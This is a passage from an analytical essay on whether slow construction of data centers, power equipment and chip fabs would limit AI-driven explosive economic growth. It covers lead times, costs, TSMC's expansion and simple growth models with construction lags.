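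Doubling the cost of the building and site would raise the total cost by only 9%, while doubling the cost of everything except the computing hardware would raise it by 42%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a slightly different split, with $26 billion per gigawatt for computing and $12 billion for construction, including land and utility works. Doubling construction costs would then raise the total from $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or by 32%.

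The effect on yearly costs is smaller still, because buildings last much longer than chips. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, the owner has to earn back 24% of the price of servers and networking each year (roughly $6.2 billion), but only 13% of the price of the facility (roughly $1.6 billion). Electricity, maintenance and other expenses bring the yearly total to $8.5 billion, so doubling construction costs would raise that total by about 18%.

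This also limits how much cheap construction can help a country. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that, excluding hardware, a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, which makes China 40% cheaper. If American construction costs fell by that much, Epoch AI's total of $38 billion would fall by 13%.

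Delays can cost much more than expensive construction. A company that has bought a gigawatt of chips but has nowhere to run them loses about $500 million a month on the hardware alone, so it will pay a lot to open a data center sooner.

### Is half of the planned capacity late?

Many news reports in 2026 said that half of the data centers planned for the year would open late or not at all. The claim comes from *Data center outlook* (Wang 2026), an analysis that the research firm Sightline Climate published on February 24. Wang counted 777 large data centers announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, with a capacity of at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 had made no visible progress, even though a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely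 to open by the end of the year.

Capacity counts as late here if it misses the date its developer announced. A project due in December 2026 is late whether it opens in January 2027 or in 2030, and the estimate doesn't separate delays from cancellations. Wang based the 30–50% range on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. But if 11 of the 16 gigawatts hadn't been started in February, nearly 70% should miss the year. Either the estimate was too low or builders were working on sites that Sightline Climate had missed.

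The claim became stronger as it spread. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) correctly described it as possible delays to projects worldwide. In April, Bloomberg applied Sightline Climate's data to the United States in an article about the country's reliance on Chinese electrical parts. TechSpot (2026) published a version in which 30–50% of American AI data centers would be "delayed or canceled" and 16 gigawatts, rather than 11, had no visible construction. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the figures to a firm called Currence, but they are the same figures, so the article does not independently confirm them.

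Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject Sightline Climate's claim of delays. They say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, their forecast of year-end capacity in North America changed by only about 1% for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for space that others build and rent out. SemiAnalysis sells a forecast that competes with Sightline Climate's, so it has a commercial reason to criticize it. The two could both be right, because Sightline Climate compares progress with developers' promises, while SemiAnalysis compares it with forecasts that already discount those promises. The SemiAnalysis comparison is better evidence of how fast crews can build.

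Even if half of the 16 gigawatts opened late, construction would still be growing. Latitude Media (2026) reported that the planned total was nearly three times what companies built in 2025, which implies about 6 gigawatts that year. Opening 8 gigawatts in 2026 would be an increase of a third, and if only 30% of the planned capacity were late, the increase would be nearly 90%. However, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that US capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later (Nowak, 2026). That total can fall because builders are finishing projects faster than they start them, and if SemiAnalysis is right about the two largest companies, it also omits a lot of capacity. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to open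 on time over the next two years.

Some projects run far behind schedule. In New Jersey, a developer building for the cloud company Nebius promised 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate. The shell went up quickly, but installing the power and cooling systems took far longer, and some equipment arrived late. In New Mexico, Oracle told investors to expect a large campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects it to get its first power in 2029. In March 2026 the state refused to let the campus's gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle also couldn't get air permits for gas turbines in time, so in April it switched to fuel cells. But these also run on gas, and in May federal regulators ordered a full review of the pipeline's route.

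### Waiting for turbines, transformers and a grid connection

Power equipment now has some of the longest *lead times*, the time between ordering something and receiving it. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts of gas turbines in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy had nearly 70 gigawatts on order and lead times of three years or more. *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of 60–70 gigawatts of annual manufacturing capacity worldwide and lead times of six years. At that capacity, the two companies' backlogs would keep every turbine factory in the world busy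 for almost three years.

Transformers and related equipment are also scarce. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by a company that sells data center services, gives lead times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. Waiting for a single small part can delay a large transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector inside the biggest transformers.

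Manufacturers are adding capacity, but slowly. A new factory takes two or three years, and the one Hitachi Energy announced in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 won't open until 2028. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030, or about 11% a year. The Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US gas turbine market, and the three biggest turbine makers are all expanding (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Manufacturers may expand faster if they believe demand will last, since a factory built for a short boom could lose money. In November, Siemens Energy said that high demand for turbines could persist through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

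A data center that wants grid power also has to join an *interconnection queue*, the list of power plants or large users waiting for permission to connect. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. In April 2026, large users had requests with the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers made up over 87% of that, but SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of the data center requests "phantom" demand from projects that nobody is likely to build. The remaining 46 gigawatts or so would still be more than half the state's record demand. A recent state law charges large users at least $100,000 for a connection study and requires them to show that they control a site, and speculative requests have started to slow.

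Workers are harder to secure in advance. The investment company BlackRock warns that the United States may not train enough electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians, according to Axios' *BlackRock's new AI warning* (2026). About 70% of supervisors in the electrical industry are baby boomers near retirement, so the industry is losing the people best able to teach newcomers. Construction trade groups say immigration raids have made shortages worse, and federal agents recently targeted workers on their way to a Meta data center in Louisiana. Introl puts the shortage of construction workers at 439,000. Official projections, which BlackRock thinks are too low, show infrastructure jobs growing 5% over ten years. At that rate, nearly all growth in building would have to come from higher output per worker or from crews leaving other projects.

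### Paying to avoid the wait

Many developers now generate their own power. At Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Projects that generate some or all of their own electricity make up under 10% of the projects Wang tracked but nearly half of announced capacity.

Gas turbine prices have risen 50%, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). If Bernstein's figure of $2.1 billion a gigawatt for turbines and generators doesn't already include that rise, the increase would add about $1 billion a gigawatt, or 3% of the cost of the site. The electricity may also cost more than grid power. Epoch AI's model uses a price of 8.3 cents a kilowatt-hour, or around $600 million a year. Doubling that price for a year would cost about as much as leaving the chips idle for five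 weeks.

Batteries can power a site during the hours when the grid is short of power, so a utility may be able to connect the site before building new plants. Oracle has agreed to supply batteries to the utility DTE for this purpose. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to run a one-gigawatt site for four hours would cost $800 million, or about 2% of the site's cost.

A data center can also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain, as the Texas law requires of large new users. A one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $1 million an hour. Shutting it down completely for 100 hours a year would therefore waste about $100 million, just over 1% of its yearly cost, and less if some of the work could wait. Agreeing to such cuts is probably the cheapest option, but it works only where the grid has spare capacity for most of the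 year.

Other companies choose sites for their access to power. Texas attracts the largest projects because it has plenty of natural gas and less red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Some firms now specialize in selling land that already has a grid connection. Remote sites add labor costs, and in Abilene, Texas, developers have had to pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Developers increasingly order prefabricated sections, which are faster to assemble and require fewer workers on site.

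Buyers of scarce equipment pay deposits to hold a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues say deposits of 10–15% are now standard for on-site power systems. Some American developers buy Chinese transformers, and developers also look for used turbines. Deposits only change who has to wait, but Chinese suppliers and prefabrication increase how much the industry can build.

### Power plants in the United States and China

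Few countries could power AI on this scale. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, while the United States and China could meet that demand more easily. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, compared with about 49 gigawatts in the United States, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Much of the new capacity in both countries is solar, which produces far less electricity over a year than it would if it always ran at its rated maximum.

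China's total capacity grew about 15% that year. If electricity had to keep pace with output, an economy growing 30% a year would need to expand capacity twice as fast for years. US capacity growth falls much further short of 30%, although the country has not needed to build quickly for most of the past two decades. Martucci reports that the Electric Power Research Institute expects data centers to use up to 17% of US electricity in 2030 and up to 20% in 2035.

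### Growth from a small base

So far, shortages have delayed many projects without stopping rapid growth. That counts against the strongest version of the weak-links argument, in which a scarce input soon halts everything else. Companies have found substitutes for a grid connection within a year or two, at a small cost compared with the price of the chips. But few other industries could afford the same methods. An AI company can lose $500 million a month when a data center opens late. The owner of a warehouse or cement works loses far less from a delay, and so can't outbid an AI company for a turbine.

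The boom also started from a small base. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. An industry that small can double by drawing workers and equipment from the rest of the economy. If data centers employ 2% of a country's electricians, they can double that number by hiring one in 49 of the others, but if they already employ half, they would have to hire all the others. When every industry tries to double at once, as in Binder's model, they can't all draw workers from one another, and growth depends on how fast the country can train electricians or build robots to replace them.

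Spending will run into the same limit. If AI investment kept growing 80% a year while the rest of the economy grew 5% in dollar terms, it would reach about 20% of GDP in roughly five years. That is about as much as the United States now invests in everything, from housing to roads. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but that continued growth at this pace would then "require an economic transformation".

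The suppliers' expansion plans are therefore a better guide to a takeoff than the number of new data centers. Siemens Energy's planned growth of 11% a year in transformer production is fast for heavy industry, but at that rate production takes almost seven years to double. The economy Binder describes would double several times in that period. Manufacturers planned for a boom that they fear could end, and they rely on human workers. With guaranteed orders and robots they could probably expand faster, but they would still have to build the new factories first.

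## How fast chip factories can be built

Data centers need chips, and chip factories (fabs) take longer to build than data centers do. xAI had the first chips running at its Colossus 2 data center less than eight months after crews began clearing land. Fabs have taken almost two years on average from the start of construction to the start of production, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's (TSMC's) first advanced fab in Arizona took nearly five. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals, so how fast it builds affects the whole AI industry.

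### From bare land to working chips

Crews first build the shell, which houses everything else. A fab can cover hundreds of acres and has to be well away from highways, airports and railways, because vibration disrupts its machines (VerWey, 2021, *No Permits, No Fabs*, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University). A modern fab also uses around five million gallons of water a day, and an advanced one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes.

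Inside the shell, builders lay pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water, and fit out a cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of dust. Then the tools arrive. These machines add thin layers of material to a silicon disc called a wafer, print patterns on the layers and etch away what the design doesn't need. The most complex are the lithography machines, which print the patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Shipping one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

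Even a fully equipped fab makes few working chips at first. Engineers have to adjust the process until the *yield*, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is high enough. Binder assumes in his growth calculations that an advanced wafer spends about 90 days in the fab, so engineers can wait three months for the full result of a change. He expects AI to shorten this tuning but not eliminate it.

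According to VerWey, the building shell accounts for 20–40% of the capital cost of a new fab, and tools make up most of the rest. Doubling the cost of the shell would therefore raise the total by 20–40%. An advanced fab now costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), which its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said would pay for four or more plants. That works out to at most $25 billion per plant.

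Tools also become more expensive with every generation of chips. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), capacity for a given number of wafers costs substantially more for its newest chips, which it calls 2-nanometer, than for the previous 3-nanometer generation. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Much of that time goes into research, which a company could skip by copying a working fab.

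### Thirty years of fab construction

VerWey found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
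| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The slowest region took only a third longer than the fastest, a small difference next to the gaps in subway costs. Very large fabs didn't take much longer either. In China, fabs with capacity for at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 days, less than the country's average for fabs of all sizes. This suggests that companies can add capacity by building bigger fabs without waiting longer for each one, which would help a takeoff.

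But construction became much slower in the United States, where the average time to build a fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642. More complicated chips can't explain most of the American increase, because Taiwan was building the most advanced fabs. VerWey emphasizes permits, but his figures count from the start of construction, so they leave out any earlier wait for permission to build. Lack of practice is another possible cause, since the United States had 55 new fab projects in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s. With so few projects, a few unusually slow ones could also distort the average.

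### TSMC in Arizona, Taiwan and Japan

Labor problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers slowed TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TSMC usually builds a fab in Taiwan in about two years and reportedly hopes to match that in Arizona, now that it knows which contractors are reliable. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, says a fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, and costs twice as much in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

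Exyte blames slow American construction on permits and on crews not building around the clock. Permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 presidential council cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Congress has since exempted many subsidized fabs from federal environmental review. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, so few builders had the necessary experience. The last two causes look temporary, because robots could work at night and crews gain experience with each fab.

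TSMC's current projects are a more recent guide. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for installing tools in Arizona, and *台积电法说会* (张) provides a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors.

| Fab | Progress by early December 2026 | High-volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Running | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | Crews installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
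| Arizona, third | Under construction, tools due in September 2027 | No firm date |
| Arizona, fourth | Site preparation under way by July | No firm date |
| Arizona, fifth | Work began on December 4 | No firm date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | Running | Late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | Under construction | 2028 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new 3-nanometer fab | Under construction | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional 3-nanometer fab | Announced in October | First half of 2028 |

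Taiwan still seems to build fabs faster than Arizona. TSMC expects the additional Tainan fab to reach high-volume production 15 to 20 months after announcing it, although some preparation may have preceded the announcement. In Arizona, construction of the third fab had begun by January 2026, so at least 20 months will pass between the start of construction and the installation of the first tools. The second Arizona fab will need roughly nine months to go from tool installation to high-volume production. If the third takes as long, it will reach high-volume production in mid-2028, early in the 2028–2030 range that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gave for its completion.

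Finishing a fab's building early doesn't guarantee that production will start early. TSMC said in January 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete, but the chipmaking machines were not due until the last quarter of the year. Some cleanroom work may have remained, or TSMC may have been waiting for the machines. Either way, faster construction would not have brought production forward by much.

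Some projects are slow because the owner is in no hurry. DIGITIMES reported in January that weak orders, along with labor shortages and expensive equipment, had delayed TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto. TSMC then decided to make 3-nanometer chips there, for which demand is much stronger.

Estimates of the extra cost of building in America vary even more than estimates of the delay. TSMC says building there costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*, while Exyte estimates twice as much. Both could be right if the higher figure covers only the building. If, for example, the building makes up 30% of a fab's cost in Taiwan and costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona, while tools cost the same in both places, the whole fab would cost 0.7 + 0.3 × 4.5, or about two, times as much in Arizona. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True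 Cost* (2025) argues that most published estimates are too high because they apply a rule of thumb for a company's first fab on a new site with inexperienced workers.

TSMC keeps expanding in Arizona despite high costs because its customers are so short of chips that they will pay for expensive factories. Its planned investment there has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, and construction should involve 12,000 to 15,000 workers, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, once called its American fabs "an exercise in futility" because he expected their chips to be too expensive to compete, as SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* recounts. But TSMC now expects its new overseas fabs to lower its 2026 gross margin by only about 2 percentage points, to around 66%.

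### What is in short supply in late 2026

In June, Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It had sent staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centers, and concluded that customers could use more chips than it could make. TSMC had a motive to describe demand as strong, because it was trying to reassure investors worried about a slowdown. But if its assessment is correct, advanced chips now limit AI more than data center buildings do.

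Chipmaking tools have become harder to get during the year. In July, TSMC told investors that it didn't foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October it described the supply of tools as tight. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) covers a speech in which the CEO, Wei, jokingly blamed the shortage on ASML and two other toolmakers, Applied Materials and Lam Research. A joke is weak evidence, but this one fits what TSMC said in October.

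Memory and packaging may also be in short supply. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. An analyst on the October call listed both as possible bottlenecks, along with the film that insulates the layers of a chip's base and the lasers that connect computers in a data center. In 2025, environmental reviews and local opposition were delaying American memory and packaging plants for Micron, SK hynix and Amkor, according to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*.

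TSMC also seems to want more factory space than it can build itself. It has been discussing whether to run production at Terafab, Elon Musk's fab project. Meanwhile, it is converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips. TrendForce reported in April that TSMC is also building new 3-nanometer fabs, although it doesn't normally add capacity for a generation of chips once it has reached its target.

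The company has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide. Over the next several years, it plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six more abroad. Its capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025 and should reach $60–64 billion in 2026. For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs predicts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

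Capacity grows more slowly than spending, partly because tools keep getting more expensive. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박. At 8% a year, it would take nine years to double. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, but from a small base, since those chips brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

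The computing power of AI chips can still grow much faster than the number of wafers, as it has since 2024, because each generation of chips does more computing and AI can take capacity from other products. But the capacity left to take will run out. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. If it took over the rest of TSMC's capacity at the same revenue per wafer, its output would rise by less than 50%.

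### Would fabs be the main limit on a takeoff?

Some people who expect explosive growth think chips would hold it back more than any other part of the physical economy. An economy that doubled every year might also need to double its production of advanced chips every year, but even the fastest fabs today take about two years to build. ASML is the only company that makes the EUV lithography machines used to produce these chips, and no amount of money could quickly create another. To ship more machines, ASML would first have to expand its own factories and its suppliers' factories. On this view, chips might not limit the economy's first doubling but could easily limit its fourth.

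Binder disagrees for two reasons. Chips make up only a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to spend far more on them than today's economy does. Companies can also make up for long lead times by starting more fabs at once.

Suppose chip output has to double every year and each factory takes two years to reach full production. Output must be four times as high in two years, so companies need factories under construction with three times their current capacity. If working factories were 1% of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones would add at most another 3%, which a fast-growing economy could afford. If each factory took five years, the unfinished ones would have 31 times current capacity and could add as much as 31%, which would be a substantial expense.

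This answer works better for an economy that is already growing fast than for one that is just starting to. Spending in the first year can't produce chips in the second if the fabs take longer than that to build. Until fabs begun in the first year open, output depends on plants already under construction and on how much more companies can get from existing ones. TSMC's past growth probably understates what it could do in an emergency, since it expands cautiously to avoid having idle fabs if demand falls. Guaranteed orders would remove much of that risk, but they wouldn't speed up the delivery of EUV machines.

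Binder acknowledges he hasn't studied chip production in detail. His simulation of the early years has only 71 industries, so a shortage of lithography machines could be hidden in the average for a much larger industry. A later version of his growth calculation gives chip fabs extra time for tuning after construction, but it assumes AI would cut this time to about a third. It also leaves out the time orders wait in toolmakers' queues.

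### How much computing a machine worker needs

Binder's claim that chips are a small part of the total depends on his estimate that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server performs about 30 quadrillion calculations per second, and Binder assumes a human brain performs one quadrillion, so the server could match 30 people working at once. It can also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000.

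At $425,000 a server, computing costs about $3,300 per worker. The table extends this to around 150 million workers, roughly the size of the US workforce, and compares the total cost with the $34 trillion of capital in Binder's model. Each server uses about 12 kilowatts.

| Computing needed per worker | Total cost | Share of $34 trillion | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's estimate | $0.5 trillion | 1.4% | 14 gigawatts |
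| 10 times as much | $4.9 trillion | 14% | 140 gigawatts |
| 100 times as much | $49 trillion | 144% | 1,400 gigawatts |

In the first row, the chips and data centers for a machine workforce the size of America's would cost less than the $740 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026. They would use about as much power as the data centers that developers had promised to open worldwide that year. Fabs would be unlikely to limit the early part of a takeoff. In the last row, computing would cost more than all other capital combined and use about as much electricity as all American power plants can produce. Chips and power would almost certainly be the main limits.

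Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that even the last row is plausible. The brain is also only a rough guide to what AI needs, because an AI system might do the same job with much less computing or much more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which fits a low computing requirement. But their estimate concerns office work, and a robot on a building site also has to process video constantly. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needs a thousand times more computing than he assumes. He expects any such problem to be brief, since the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

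People who expect a chip bottleneck can accept Binder's lower estimate of the computing required and still argue that chip production will grow too slowly. Suppose the economy starts with five times the computing its machine workers need, and its output doubles every year. If computing grows by only 41% a year, the rate that Davidson and Hadshar's figures imply for constant spending on steadily better chips, the surplus runs out after about four and a half years. If nothing could replace chips, growth would then fall to 41% a year. That is well below what Binder calculates for an automated economy, but still above the threshold for explosive growth.

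Better software could postpone the shortage by letting each chip do more work. Companies could also use older kinds of chips, which don't require EUV machines. TSMC reports weak demand for many of its older products, so some of the capacity to make them may be available. But older chips use more electricity per calculation, so relying on them would mean building more data centers and power plants.

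## How slow or costly building would have to be, and whether AI could speed it up

Chip fabs, turbines and power lines take years to build, but an economy can still grow fast if it starts enough of them. How slow or expensive building would have to be to prevent explosive growth depends on how fast the economy could grow otherwise. The calculations below illustrate this with round numbers. They assume full automation, so they don't address whether robots will ever replace electricians.

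### How expensive structures would have to be

Suppose it takes $1.25 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and half of that capital is structures. If the economy reinvests all its output and new capital starts producing at once, it grows at a rate of 1/1.25, or 0.80 a year. This is close to Binder's result for plants that run around the clock. Like his rates, this one compounds continuously, so the threshold for explosive growth is 0.26.

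Now suppose that each structure costs m times as much as before, while equipment costs the same:

growth = 1 / (0.625 + 0.625m)

| Cost of structures | Growth rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.80 | 123% |
| 2 times | 0.53 | 70% |
| 3 times | 0.40 | 49% |
| 5.1 times | 0.26 | 30% |
| 10 times | 0.15 | 16% |

Structures would have to cost about five times as much to bring growth down to 30% a year. Most cost differences between countries are much smaller. Outside New York, American subway tunnels cost 57% more than those in other countries, and Exyte estimates that a fab costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Of the examples in the previous sections, only the Second Avenue Subway, at 8 to 12 times the cost of a comparable line abroad, is clearly past the threshold. The relative price of US structures rose 81% between 1970 and 2020, and at that pace it would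 take well over a century to rise fivefold.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Structures would need to cost only about four times as much if 5% of capital wore out each year, and only twice as much if people consumed half of all output. But the equation assumes that firms need just as many structures however expensive they become. If firms could substitute equipment for structures with an elasticity of one, the cost would have to rise about ninefold.

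### How long building would have to take

A *construction lag* is the time between committing resources to a project and getting output from it. In a growing economy, the factories that open today come from investment that firms made when the economy was smaller. If output grows at a rate g and the lag is L years, that earlier investment was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy:

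g = a · e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without any lag, again 0.80. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a 2008 model of this kind by the economist Bambi, in which capital becomes productive only after a fixed period.

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. For a lag of two years, a guess of 0.38 gives 0.80 × e^(−0.76), or about 0.37, so the guess is nearly right.

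| Average lag | Growth rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 123% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 81% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 46% |
| 4.2 years | 0.26 | 30% |
| 8 years | 0.18 | 20% |

The first two years of delay reduce growth more than the next six, because the slower an economy grows, the less it loses by waiting another year.

A long lag also reduces the benefit of better technology. With a two-year lag, doubling the productivity of capital raises growth from 0.38 to 0.54, an increase of about 40%.

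In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu tested a milder kind of delay, in which some of each year's investment becomes useful quickly and some much later. They found only a minor reduction in growth, even with delays of a few years. With the numbers used here, an average delay of two years spread out in this way would lower the growth rate from 0.80 to 0.43. That is more than a minor reduction, but growth would still be well above the threshold.

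Structures usually take longer to build than equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives them separate lags and starts from a growth rate of 0.79. A two-year lag for structures alone lowers the rate to 0.49, which is higher than the 0.38 in the table because only about half of the capital is delayed. Adding a half-year lag for equipment lowers the rate to 0.46.

The thresholds are much lower for an economy that would grow more slowly to begin with. The middle row below uses Binder's growth rate for solar power at costs projected for 2030.

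| Type of economy | Growth rate with no lag | Cost of structures that lowers growth to 30% | Lag that lowers growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 0.80 | 5.1 times | 4.2 years |
| All output reinvested, solar power | 0.45 | 2.4 times | 2.1 years |
| Half of output consumed | 0.40 | 2.0 times | 1.6 years |

Several moderate obstacles together could therefore keep growth below the threshold, though none could alone. If people consumed half of output and structures cost twice as much, growth would be about 31% a year even if every project opened instantly. Almost any delay would then push it below the threshold.

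### Half the building time, but little of the wait for a permit

The lag in these equations is shorter than the construction time because builders spend money gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, they pay for its foundations a year before it opens and for its last machines shortly before. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore sets the lag at about half the construction time.

This rule is slightly too generous for long projects in a fast-growing economy, because the earliest spending waits longest and the cost of waiting compounds. If builders spend evenly over T years, the exact growth rate is:

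g = ln(1 + aT) / T

If a is 0.80, growth falls to 30% a year when everything takes about 7.3 years to build, rather than the 8.5 years the rule implies. Subway lines in the United States that are mostly tunneled take 7.5 years on average. An economy in which every factory, machine and power plant took that long would still grow just under 30% a year if it reinvested everything. If people consumed half of output, growth would fall to 30% with a building time of about three years.

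Waiting for permits barely affects growth because developers spend little before they get them. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and takes a year to build, after a three-year wait for a permit. The developer spends $3 million on designs and studies during the wait and the other $97 million during construction. The average dollar is then spent 0.56 years before the plant is finished, compared with 0.50 years without the permit wait. If every project were like this, growth would fall only from 0.59 to 0.58.

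If a court instead halted every plant for three years when it was half finished, half of the money would be tied up for three more years. The average lag would rise from half a year to two years, and growth would drop from 0.59 to 0.38. A fast-growing economy could therefore gain more from letting construction continue during a lawsuit, as the December 2026 permitting law does for federal environmental reviews, than from shortening the reviews.

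### Why a limit on starts is a stronger brake

A construction delay slows growth to a new steady rate, but a fixed limit on how much building can start each year makes the growth rate keep falling, however efficient the economy is.

Suppose an economy has 100 factories and could double that number every year, but officials approve only 100 new ones a year. The number of factories grows 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 33% in the third and 25% in the fourth. Doubling the limit to 200 a year would delay the drop below 30% growth by only one year, from the fourth year to the fifth.

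For the economy to keep growing 30% a year, the supply of any input that projects can't do without would also have to grow 30% a year. Such inputs include permits, trained electricians and the lithography machines that advanced fabs need.

### Slow growth in the first few years

The equations describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries for fast growth. In Binder's simulation, which starts from today's economy, construction lags delay the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

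He also tested longer lags and lower investment. The table shows the number of years until energy output first doubles, assuming that plants run around the clock and consumption never falls below its current level.

| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Energy output doubles within seven years even in the slowest case. Binder takes this as evidence that lags don't change the basic timescale, but growth in most of these cases isn't explosive at first. A first doubling in 4.1 years means growth of about 18% a year, and one in 6.7 years, as in the slowest case, means about 11%. With no limit on investment and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes only 1.9 years, or about 44% a year. In the slowest case, it takes more than 3.3 years, so energy output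 grows less than 24% a year throughout the first decade.

The lag in that slowest case is only one year, which corresponds to about two years of construction. Fabs have taken almost two years to build on average, and many power plants take longer. The result also depends on investing no more than 30% of output, which may be too little if the returns are as high as Binder expects. Energy is one of the slowest parts of his simulated economy to expand, so total output could grow faster than energy, at least at first.

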